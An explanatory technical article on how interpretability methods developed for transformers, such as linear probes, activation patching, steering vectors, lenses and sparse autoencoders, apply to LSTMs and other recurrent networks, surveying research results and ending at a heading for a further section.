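# Why interpretability methods built for transformers struggle with LSTMs, GANs, diffusion models and deep Q-networks

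## What the transformer tools do and what they take for granted

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Most of its current methods took their present form in work on the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other large language model. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many small steps to produce an image. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward for each move available in a game. Researchers have applied the transformer methods to all of these networks, with mixed results, and any explanation of the failures has to start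 with what the methods require of a network.

Some of the methods are older than the transformer, which dates from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, goes back to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 word-by-word analysis of the internal states of a small recurrent network, and dates the spread of probing to a series of papers that began around 2015. The transformer's internal layout happened to suit the old tools and made several new ones possible.

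### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. Each entry in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron. In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across an image, the counterpart of a unit is a channel, which is a map of values over all image positions. A layer with $d$ units turns each input into a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

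In a plain network every layer replaces the activations of the layer before. A transformer does not do this. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector on arrival at layer $l$. The function $f_l$ is either an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Writing the recursion out gives a plain sum:

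$$x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(x_{L-1})$$

At the end, the transformer multiplies $x_L$ by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because every layer works on the same vector, a researcher can read that vector at any depth and compare the readings. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the score of each output token splits into one contribution per component. Edits profit as well. If a researcher adds some vector $\delta$ at layer $l$, the final vector becomes

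$$x'_L = x_L + \delta + \sum_{k \ge l} \big[f_k(x'_k) - f_k(x_k)\big]$$

An edit to a transformer's running state reaches the output unchanged, along with any changes it causes in what the later layers do. In a network that multiplied its running state by something at each step, or overwrote it, the edit might not reach the output intact.

The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. Barez and colleagues explain that most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and that for a fixed input the remainder is a single scale factor that multiplies every contribution equally. An edit changes that factor, so the sum is then only an approximation.

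### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input or output that a network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a sentence being about the past. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum, $x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on this input. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, while the weak form covers only some.

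Directions need not line up with units. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives single units a special status. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. Single neurons also proved hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

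The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. If few features are present at a time, a network can store far more than $d$ of them with slight interference, and each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis rather than an established fact about large language models, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

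### The tools

A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from an activation $x$: $p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. To train it, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activation at one layer (often on the last token) and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ by logistic regression. A successful probe shows that the property can be read linearly from the activation, but not that the network uses it.

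Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular part of its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, replaces part of the activations in the first run with the corresponding part from the second, and looks at how the output changes. If the first run now gives the second run's answer, the replaced part carried the difference between the inputs.

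Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of swapping the activation for another. The new activation is $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $x$ is the original, $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ can be the weights of a probe, or the average activation on texts that have a property minus the average on texts that lack it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer $l$, computing $W_U x_l$ instead of $W_U x_L$, which gives the tokens that the model would predict if the computation stopped there. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a learned linear map with an offset, computing $W_U(A_l x_l + b_l)$. Each layer has its own map, trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

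All of these except the logit and tuned lenses need somebody to choose a property or a contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the features without being told what to look for. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in a large dictionary. Training minimises

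$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sum of the entries of $z$, penalizes every active dictionary entry, so that only a few are active for any input. The number of active entries would be a more natural penalty, but it has no useful slope for gradient descent. Training also fixes the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without activating fewer entries. The penalty also shrinks all activations, a side effect that newer variants avoid. The common TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. A dictionary entry that never activates on the test data is called a dead feature and wastes space in the dictionary.

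### A worked example

A toy transformer has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "warm" and "cold". Its prompt is "In January the weather is". At the last token, the stream starts at $x_0 = (2, 0)$. An attention block brings in information about the month by adding $(1, -1)$, and an MLP adds $(0, 0.5)$, so the stream ends at $(3, -0.5)$. The unembedding takes the dot product of this vector with $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "warm" and $(0.8, -0.6)$ for "cold", which gives scores of 1.4 and 2.7. A softmax turns these scores into a probability of 79 percent for "cold".

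The score of "cold" is the sum of 1.6 from the starting vector, 1.4 from the attention block and −0.3 from the MLP. The attention block contributes −0.2 to "warm", so the month shifts the prediction toward "cold". The logit lens already gives "cold" a probability of 88 percent right after the attention block, where the vector is $(3, -1)$.

To steer the model, we add $2v$ at that point, where $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the direction of "warm". The vector becomes $(4.2, 0.6)$ and, after the MLP, $(4.2, 1.1)$. The score for "warm" rises by 2, to 3.4, and the score for "cold" stays at 2.7 because its direction is perpendicular to $v$. The model now gives "warm" a probability of 67 percent.

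Patching has a similar effect without using a direction. Suppose that on "In July the weather is" the attention block adds $(-1, 2)$. Substituting that output into the January run makes the final vector $(1, 2.5)$, which gives scores of 2.6 for "warm" and −0.7 for "cold", so "warm" gets 96 percent. A linear probe with weights $v$ would also have separated the two runs, since its output after the attention block is 1.0 for January and 2.2 for July.

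For simplicity, the MLP in this example adds the same vector whatever happens before it. A real MLP takes the edited vector as input, so it may add something quite different.

### Five conditions

Every step of the example depended on some property of the network, and the sparse autoencoder depends on one more. Together, these properties form a checklist for examining any architecture.

1. Components add their outputs to a shared space. Without this, a score does not split into contributions, and an edit at one point may never reach the output.
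2. Features are directions in that space. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all assume it, and would miss a feature that the network encodes in some curved or multiplicative way.
3. A direction keeps its meaning from place to place, that is, from one layer, token, time step or image position to another. Otherwise each place needs its own probe, steering vector and dictionary. The plain logit lens fails outright, since it uses the last layer's map on earlier layers.
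4. A known map leads from the space to outputs that have names. In a language model the unembedding does this for every word in the vocabulary. Pixels have no names, and neither do estimates of reward beyond the handful of moves they belong to.
5. The data are varied enough that each feature is rare. A sparse autoencoder can only separate two features if they occur apart often enough. If some property is present in every input, it disappears into the constant offset, or the autoencoder spreads it over many entries.

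Activation patching depends on very little of the transformer's structure. It works on any network that a researcher can run twice and interrupt partway through. The transformer's residual stream makes the results easier to interpret because it is a sum of component outputs, so replacing one output directly changes only one term. Activation patching should therefore be the easiest of these tools to apply to other architectures.

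Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the mathematics behind the last condition, using older results on sparse dictionaries. Suppose that no two different combinations of at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation, and that the data include a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ such combinations, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary. Then only one dictionary fits the data exactly, up to the order and scale of its entries. For their test on artificial data, with 16 features of which three are active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 samples. They used 50,000, and TopK autoencoders still recovered the true directions with a mean similarity of about 0.97. So the bound is loose, but it grows very quickly with the size of the dictionary, and real text comes nowhere near covering the combinations for a dictionary of many thousand entries.

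### How far the conditions hold in transformers

All five assumptions have exceptions in transformers too, and a fair comparison has to account for the tools' well-documented weaknesses there. For instance, finding that a third of a dictionary's features are dead on a diffusion model would not set it apart from language models, where Barez and colleagues report 10 to 50 percent dead features for poorly tuned sparse autoencoders.

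The sum is the safest of the five assumptions. It is exact apart from normalisation, but its terms need not be meaningful parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that attention heads, like neurons, respond to unrelated things, and that some representations seem to stretch over several layers. Locating a computation by patching also gives less control than one might hope, partly because other components compensate when researchers disable one, which is known as the hydra effect.

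The evidence favours the weak form of the hypothesis, that features are often linear directions. Probes and steering vectors work for many properties in many models, which would be hard to explain otherwise. The strong form has counterexamples, including a small recurrent network that stores a sequence by magnitude. In large language models, the best-known exceptions are features that need more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the days of the week form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, a mid-sized language model, and so do the months. When they moved an activation around the ring, the model's predictions of day and month names changed, so the ring is not an artefact of the plotting method.

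A dictionary of single directions is poorly suited to representing a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature fills $m$ dimensions and the autoencoder may use only $k < m$ entries for it at once, the number of entries needed grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$, where $t$ is the length of the activation and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. For a ring and one entry at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. If the autoencoder can use two entries at a time, two directions are enough. But even then, adding directions lowers the usual penalty on $z$, because an entry that points straight at an input incurs a smaller penalty than a mixture of two. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 entries of an ordinary autoencoder that respond to month names, and the 12 strongest accounted for only 28 percent of the activation. In their own variant, which uses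 small subspaces as dictionary entries, two groups accounted for 67 percent. On GPT-2, at a matched budget, the variant reconstructed activations less well.

The tuned lens corrects the logit lens because directions do not fully keep their meaning from layer to layer. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the tuned lens's learned map with the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final vector. Barez and colleagues report that it is most informative between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its readings are noise below that range and only repeat the coming output above it. Because the outputs are named by tokens, a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as photoperiodism, appears under a fragment like "photo", if it appears at all.

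A map to the output is very useful when the output has a simple name. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) turned both lenses, sparse autoencoders and probes into editing tools and tried to steer four language models towards chosen topics on 210 open-ended prompts. The lenses beat the autoencoders and probes for simple, concrete topics. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes pick up accidental correlations in their training data and that the automatic labels of autoencoder entries are often wrong. Edits strong enough to work also tended to damage the text, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than editing.

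Sparse autoencoders have attracted most of the criticism. One failure is absorption, where a specific dictionary entry takes over part of a more general entry's direction. For example, an entry for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because "short" has its own entry, which makes the general entry an unreliable detector. Another failure is splitting, where an entry such as "bank" can divide into several in a larger dictionary. This is helpful if the new entries distinguish investment banks from river banks, but not if they merely respond to the string "bank".

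A more troubling problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). On Pythia 160M, a small model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each shared 42 percent of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, they shared 30 percent. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Many of the unshared entries had sensible interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't show that an entry would appear in a second run.

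Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. The two papers' numbers are closer than they look, because this one is an average similarity over all pairs, which can be high even when many pairs fall below 0.7. The two groups do disagree about how TopK compares with the standard design. Song and colleagues find TopK far more consistent on artificial data, where they could set $k$ to the true value, but Paulo and Belrose find it less consistent on real activations, where nobody knows the true value or whether there is one. The result on real activations matters more in practice.

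*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this disagreement so far. It trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry had a similar one in the other runs. The average was about 0.75, but few entries were near it. Many came back in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Switching off stable entries hurt both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capitals and punctuation. Together, though, the unstable entries spanned much the same subspace in every run. Each run divided that subspace differently, which one would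 also expect of features with more than one dimension. The condition about rare features therefore seems to have a lower limit, below which a feature is too rare for dictionaries to learn it consistently.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether having sparse autoencoders helps researchers build better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and mainly used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. For each task they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then added probes on autoencoder entries to the choice and checked whether the test result improved. With plenty of balanced data, they selected the autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result fell slightly. They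 then made the tasks harder, expecting ready-made concepts to help most when labels are few or unreliable. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, skewed the classes to 5 percent against 95, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoders brought no average gain in any of these settings. On eight further tests, where the test texts differed from the training texts (for instance, by being in another language), the autoencoder probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression on the raw activations.

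## LSTMs: information held in a cell state behind a gate

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine how the system goes on, so that the rest of the past no longer matters. In symbols,

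$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t), \qquad y_t = G(h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The functions $F$ and $G$ use the same weights at every step. A transformer can go back to the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but a recurrent network has only its state. Anything it needs from the first line of a document must still be there at the last line.

In the simplest recurrent networks, $F$ overwrites the whole state at every step. These networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal passes back through one multiplication per step and usually shrinks to almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to avoid this.

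### Two vectors and three gates

An LSTM carries two vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$. At every step it computes three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate $\tilde c_t$ for what to write:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

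$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass on. The output layer, any further LSTM layer and the next step's gates all take $h_t$ as input, and none takes $c_t$ directly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the memory of a well-trained LSTM as several hundred steps.

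*Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, explains that the first LSTM had no forget gate and carried the cell state forward with a fixed weight of 1, so that $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$. This is the residual-stream equation with time steps in place of layers, so the transformer tools would have suited it well. On long continuous input, however, the cell values kept growing until the cell could no longer memorise anything. Resetting them by hand works only if the input has clear beginnings. The forget gate replaced the fixed weight with a learned one, so the cell state was no longer a plain sum of updates.

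### A stored value that a probe can miss

Suppose an LSTM with a single unit records an open quotation mark as a cell value of 3. Since $\tanh(3)$ is about 0.995, the hidden state is about 0.01 when the output gate is at 0.01 and about 0.9 when the gate is at 0.9, even though the cell value is the same. A linear probe on the hidden state that learned its threshold on steps with an open gate would wrongly classify a step with a closed gate as outside a quotation.

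The output gate varies with the input, so a probe can't compensate for it with one large weight, as it could if the gate always stood at 0.01. A hidden value of 0.01 can come from a cell value of 3 behind a gate of 0.01, or from a cell value of 0.011 behind a gate of 0.9. No classifier can tell the two apart from that number alone, though with many units it may find the answer elsewhere in the vector. The tanh function hides more information because it maps cell values of 3 and 6 both to roughly 1, which matters for any cell that counts or otherwise stores information by magnitude.

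The obvious remedy is to probe $c_t$ instead. This takes no extra work, and some of the best-known results on LSTMs came from it. But a positive result then means something different, because a property found in $c_t$ may stay behind a closed gate for the rest of the sequence and never affect the output, while a property in $h_t$ is at least available to the rest of the network. This choice doesn't arise in a transformer, where the researcher probes the same vector that the later layers read.

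### What the gates do to an edit

Writing out the cell update over $k$ steps gives

$$c_{t+k} = \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{t+k} f_s\Big) \odot c_t \; + \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+k} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t+k} f_r\Big) \odot i_s \odot \tilde c_s$$

The cell state is still a sum of contributions, one per time step, but every later forget gate multiplies each of them. A vector $\delta$ added to the cell at step $t$ has shrunk to $\delta \odot \prod f_s$ by step $t+k$, so how much of it survives depends on the text that follows. If a unit's forget gate stays at 0.95 for ten steps, 60 percent of the edit remains. If the gate drops to 0.05 at just one of those steps, perhaps because a sentence ended, only 3 percent of the same edit remains.

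The size of the effect also depends on the cell's current value. Adding 1 to a cell value of 0 raises $\tanh(c_t)$ by 0.76, but adding 1 to a cell value of 3 raises it by only 0.004. The output gate then scales either change.

An edit to one hidden unit also spreads by a second route. The hidden state feeds the next step's gates and candidate, so the edit changes what other units keep and write. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) mapped these connections in LSTM language models using the weights from each hidden unit to the other units' input and forget gates. In a transformer, later layers also respond to an edit, but the edit itself remains as a term in the final sum.

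Of the five conditions, the shared sum holds only with weights that change from input to input, and a direction is not guaranteed to mean the same thing at two time steps. LSTMs are easier to interpret than transformers in one respect, because their gates act on each unit separately. This rules out the rotations that a residual stream allows and gives a reason to expect meaning in single units.

### Single units that track quotes, sentiment and number

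Early work examined single units. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and of the Linux kernel source code (6.2 million). They then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Another cell's value fell steadily from the start of a line to its end, and others followed the nesting depth of the code. They also counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1, and found cells whose forget gate was almost always above 0.9. A large share of the cells showed no pattern a person could name. Because the study relied on inspection, it did not establish whether the network used the cells with recognisable patterns.

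The evidence for the sentiment neuron is stronger. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. They represented each text by the tanh of the final cell state, without applying the output gate. A sparse linear probe for sentiment put much of its weight on one unit. A single threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1 during generation, the network produced positive or negative reviews, respectively.

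That last experiment is a form of steering. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at every step. If they had set it only once, its later value would have depended on the forget gate and on what the network later added to the cell.

The most complete account of a single unit concerns grammatical number. In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a language model with two layers of 650 units. They tested whether it gave a higher probability to the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", where a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb. They then switched off the 1,300 units one at a time, and two had an unusually large effect on long-distance agreement. Switching off one lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for singular subjects, and switching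 off the other did the same for plural subjects. Other units also encoded number, but only over short distances, and an intervening noun overwrote the information they held.

Between the subject and the verb, the two number units kept their cell values and took in nothing new because their forget gates stayed near 1 and their input gates near 0. The group also found a unit that was active over exactly this stretch of the sentence and had strong connections to the number units' gates. This kind of analysis requires recording the gates at each word as well as the activations they control. A residual stream has no gate on its running sum, so there is nothing comparable to record.

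Ablation, or switching a unit off, has the same weakness in an LSTM as in a transformer. If several units share a function, removing any one of them may change little. Ablation revealed the number units because the network happened to concentrate long-distance agreement in two units.

### The state as a dynamical system

A different line of work ignores single units and asks how the whole state moves. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak looked for fixed points, which are states that the network maps onto themselves as long as the input stays constant. For a network that runs in discrete steps, the search starts from many states that the network visits in normal operation and minimises

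$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h, x) - h\|^2$$

A minimum of zero is a fixed point, and a small positive minimum is a slow point, where the state barely changes. A linear approximation describes the motion near either kind of point. If $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, a small displacement $\delta$ becomes roughly $J\delta$ after one step. A displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ is multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$ at each step. It halves every step if $\lambda$ is 0.5, but about 37 percent of it is left after 100 steps if $\lambda$ is 0.99.

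One of their tests used a plain recurrent network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input carried an occasional pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The three signs can combine in eight ways, and the trained network stored each combination as a stable fixed point. Unstable fixed points lay between the stable ones, and a pulse that changed a sign moved the state past an unstable point to the neighbouring stable one.

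In *Reverse Engineering Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification Reveals Line Attractor Dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to LSTMs and other recurrent networks that they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The approximate fixed points formed a line. Displacements along this line lasted for a very long time, while those in other directions died out quickly. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, so the state's position along the line was a running total of sentiment, which a linear output layer read off.

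A researcher can use the line attractor to predict how long an edit will last, which neither a probe nor a steering vector shows. The component of the edit along the line will persist, and the rest will soon disappear. This account is also compatible with the sentiment neuron, since a unit whose forget gate stays near 1 while its input gate stays near 0 would be a line attractor along a single axis.

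Fixed-point analysis needs a constant input, which ordinary text never supplies. For an LSTM, the state has to include both $h_t$ and $c_t$, which doubles the number of dimensions. The linear approximation is accurate only near the points where it is computed. Both tasks were also simple enough to be described by a few fixed points or a single line. A recurrent language model that has to track topic, syntax and open brackets at once is unlikely to have such a simple description.

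### Reading memory off the forget gate

The forget gate offers what looks like a much cheaper estimate of how long a unit keeps its value. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) derives it for a network that receives no input after some step. If the forget gate then depends only on its bias, it takes the constant value $f_0 = \sigma(b_f)$, and the cell value shrinks by a factor of $e$ every

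$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f_0}$$

steps. For a network that reads real text, the same work estimates $T$ from a unit's average forget-gate value over a set of test sequences. As *Slower is Better* (2021) points out, the exponential decay follows only if one ignores the information that leaks back through the hidden state.

Even without such leakage, a forget gate's average value does not show whether a unit preserves its state, because what survives depends on the product of the gate values. If the gate is 0.99 for 100 steps, 37 percent of the original value remains. If it is 1 for 99 steps and 0 for one, the average is also 0.99, but nothing remains. A low average can mislead too, since a gate that averages 0.5 over 100 steps may have been fully open for the 50 that mattered. Even a forget gate that stays at 1 does not protect a value if the input gate keeps letting new content be added to it.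 Lakretz and colleagues avoided the problem by examining the gate values at each word between subject and verb.

Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) point out in *The RNN Homunculus* that an LSTM can hold a value for a long time only if training has taught its gates to do so, and that the gates learn through the same long chain of steps that makes recurrent networks hard to train. They tested LSTMs on sequences in which the first and last tokens together determined one of four labels, with only filler in between. LSTMs trained only on such sequences dropped to about 50 percent accuracy when the sequences were long, which is what a network gets by reading one of the two tokens and guessing the other. When the researchers changed 20 percent of the training examples so that both informative tokens fell within the last ten positions, accuracy on the long-range test sequences rose to roughly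 90 percent or more. The architecture was the same in both cases, so you can't tell much about what a trained network keeps in its cell state from the fact that it has one.

### Following an edit through time

Changing a network's state and tracking the change is a more direct way to find out what the network keeps. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, did this in small world models, networks that predict how an environment will develop. The environment was a square box in which two discs move, bounce off the walls and collide. Each disc's position and velocity in two dimensions, eight numbers in all, describe it completely. The model received five frames, missed two, received one more, and then predicted twelve steps without further observations.

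Most of their models used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs and have no separate cell. A GRU's update is $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$, where the gate $z_t$ controls how much of the old state to keep and $\tilde h_t$ is the new candidate. The state of these models had 192 numbers.

In earlier work, the two researchers had found that editing this state within a four-dimensional subspace was enough to change a disc's velocity. They found the subspace by comparing the model's states in pairs of runs that differed only in a velocity at the last observed frame. They used a linear map to turn the desired change into four coefficients, then applied the resulting vector, which would be called a steering vector in work on transformers, to the state once, right after the last observation. The model then predicted the future that the new velocity would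 produce.

The new experiment asked where the edit goes. At each later step $k$, Chen and Liu subtracted the state of the unedited run from that of the edited run and called the difference $\delta_k$. They compared it with two subspaces. One was the original four-dimensional subspace. The other was that subspace after the network's own dynamics had carried it forward, which they computed by multiplying its four directions by the Jacobians of the unedited run, one per step:

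$$U_k = J_{k-1} J_{k-2} \cdots J_0\, U_0$$

After one step, the original subspace contained only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the difference's squared length in three trained models, while the carried subspace contained 86.9 to 97.4 percent. After twelve steps, the ranges were 1.4 to 10.6 percent and 87.8 to 98.3 percent. For comparison, a random vector of 192 numbers has on average 2 percent of its squared length in any given four-dimensional subspace. So the directions that changed the velocity at one step contained little of the edit at the next, although the edit still filled only about four dimensions.

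The timing of the edit is a likelier contributor than physics alone. A changed velocity soon becomes a changed position, but after a single short step the discs have hardly moved, and the difference in velocity is usually still all there. The edit is made just after the model has taken in an observation, while every later step runs without one, and the network may encode the same velocity differently in the two situations. The comparison with the original subspace does not distinguish such a sudden change in encoding from steady drift.

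Chen and Liu also tested whether the carried edit still worked. They took the unedited run's state at a later step, added the difference that the Jacobians predicted, and let the model continue. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect of the original edit, the typical result ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 across nine GRU models, each tested with and without altered collisions. Sixteen of the eighteen tests also passed controls with a reversed edit, an edit meant for the other disc, and an unrelated direction from the same subspace.

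The LSTM in this study had one layer and almost the same number of weights as the GRU models. Its state had 384 numbers, 192 in the hidden state and 192 in the cell, and only the hidden state fed the output. In the development models, edits in one, two or four dimensions did not work, but edits in six did. In three newly trained LSTMs, the carried subspace contained 93.6 to 99.7 percent of the difference between the edited and unedited runs, and restarting from the predicted difference recovered 89 to 99 percent of the effect.

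These numbers are better than those for the GRUs, but the test was easier. For the GRUs, a linear map computed the edit from the desired change in velocity. For the LSTMs, Chen and Liu first ran the network on the altered observation, took the difference between the two resulting states, and kept the part that lay in six fitted directions. They therefore knew the target state before making the edit, whereas someone trying to steer a network usually does not. They also ran no equivalent of the GRU controls on the LSTMs and did not report what share of the edit stayed in the original subspace. The results show that an LSTM carries a compact edit forward in a predictable way, but they do not show how quickly the edit leaves the directions in which it started.

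A steering vector for such a network is therefore tied to one time step. To use it at another step, one must transform it with the Jacobians, which depend on the particular run. The Jacobian lens for language models makes a related correction between layers, but it uses a single average over many texts. Averaging may work less well for recurrent networks whose gates respond strongly to the input, though Chen and Liu did not try averaging.

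The size of the edit also matters, because doubling a steering vector does not reliably double its effect. Around an edited GRU state, the derivatives ranked the effects of 52 small test edits almost perfectly. But for the full edit, a linear prediction from the unedited state missed the actual change over the next eight steps by 19 to 116 percent, depending on the model and the situation. The error was larger in every model when the edit changed whether the discs would collide.

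### Swapping the cell between two inputs

None of this shows whether the cell holds a particular piece of information. A natural test is to apply activation patching to the cell. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, ran this test on a transformer that applies one block repeatedly and has an LSTM-style cell beside its residual stream. The cell has the usual three gates, and after each pass the model adds $o \odot \tanh(c)$ to the stream. Unlike in an ordinary LSTM, much of the model's information can travel in the stream, so there is more reason to test what the cell holds.

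The model had to run Rule 30, a simple rule that turns a row of 64 black or white squares into the next row and produces chaotic patterns. After up to 12 or 20 steps, it had to reproduce an earlier row, for example the one from three steps back. Kavuncu and Hafez first set the cell state to zero just before the answer. The share of perfectly recalled rows fell from 86 to 59 percent in models trained on up to 12 steps, and from 68 to 39 percent in those trained on up to 20. The models still gave the current row, which requires no memory, with 99 percent of squares correct.

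Zeroing the cell shows that it matters for recall, but the cell might have held only a signal that the model needs to find the row elsewhere. To test whether the cell held the row itself, Kavuncu and Hafez ran the model on two unrelated inputs, A and B, replaced the cell in A's run with the one from B's run, and asked for an earlier row. They scored only the squares on which the two correct answers differ. In all six trained models, the answer followed B for some rows. The peak share of squares that matched B ranged from 37 to 100 percent across the models, compared with at most 5 percent without the swap. One model, asked for the row from two steps back, returned B's row without error on 99.6 percent of the inputs.

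For other rows the answer remained A's, which means that the model had kept those rows in its residual stream. Models trained with the same architecture and data differed in which rows they stored in the cell. A finding about where one trained LSTM-style network keeps a piece of information therefore may not hold for another copy.

The choice of intervention also mattered. Closing the output gate for one step to hide the memory also damaged the answers for the current row, so the drop in recall could not be attributed to memory loss alone. In models trained only to run the rule forward, Kavuncu and Hafez skipped the cell's contribution to the stream for a single step. The state right after that step still gave 93 to 100 percent of the squares correctly, and the cell was intact. One step later, accuracy had fallen to between 56 and 75 percent, and no run produced the right row again. A probe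 on the state right after the skipped step would have found nearly all the information, but in a form that the next step could not use.

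## A small recurrent network that stores a sequence by magnitude

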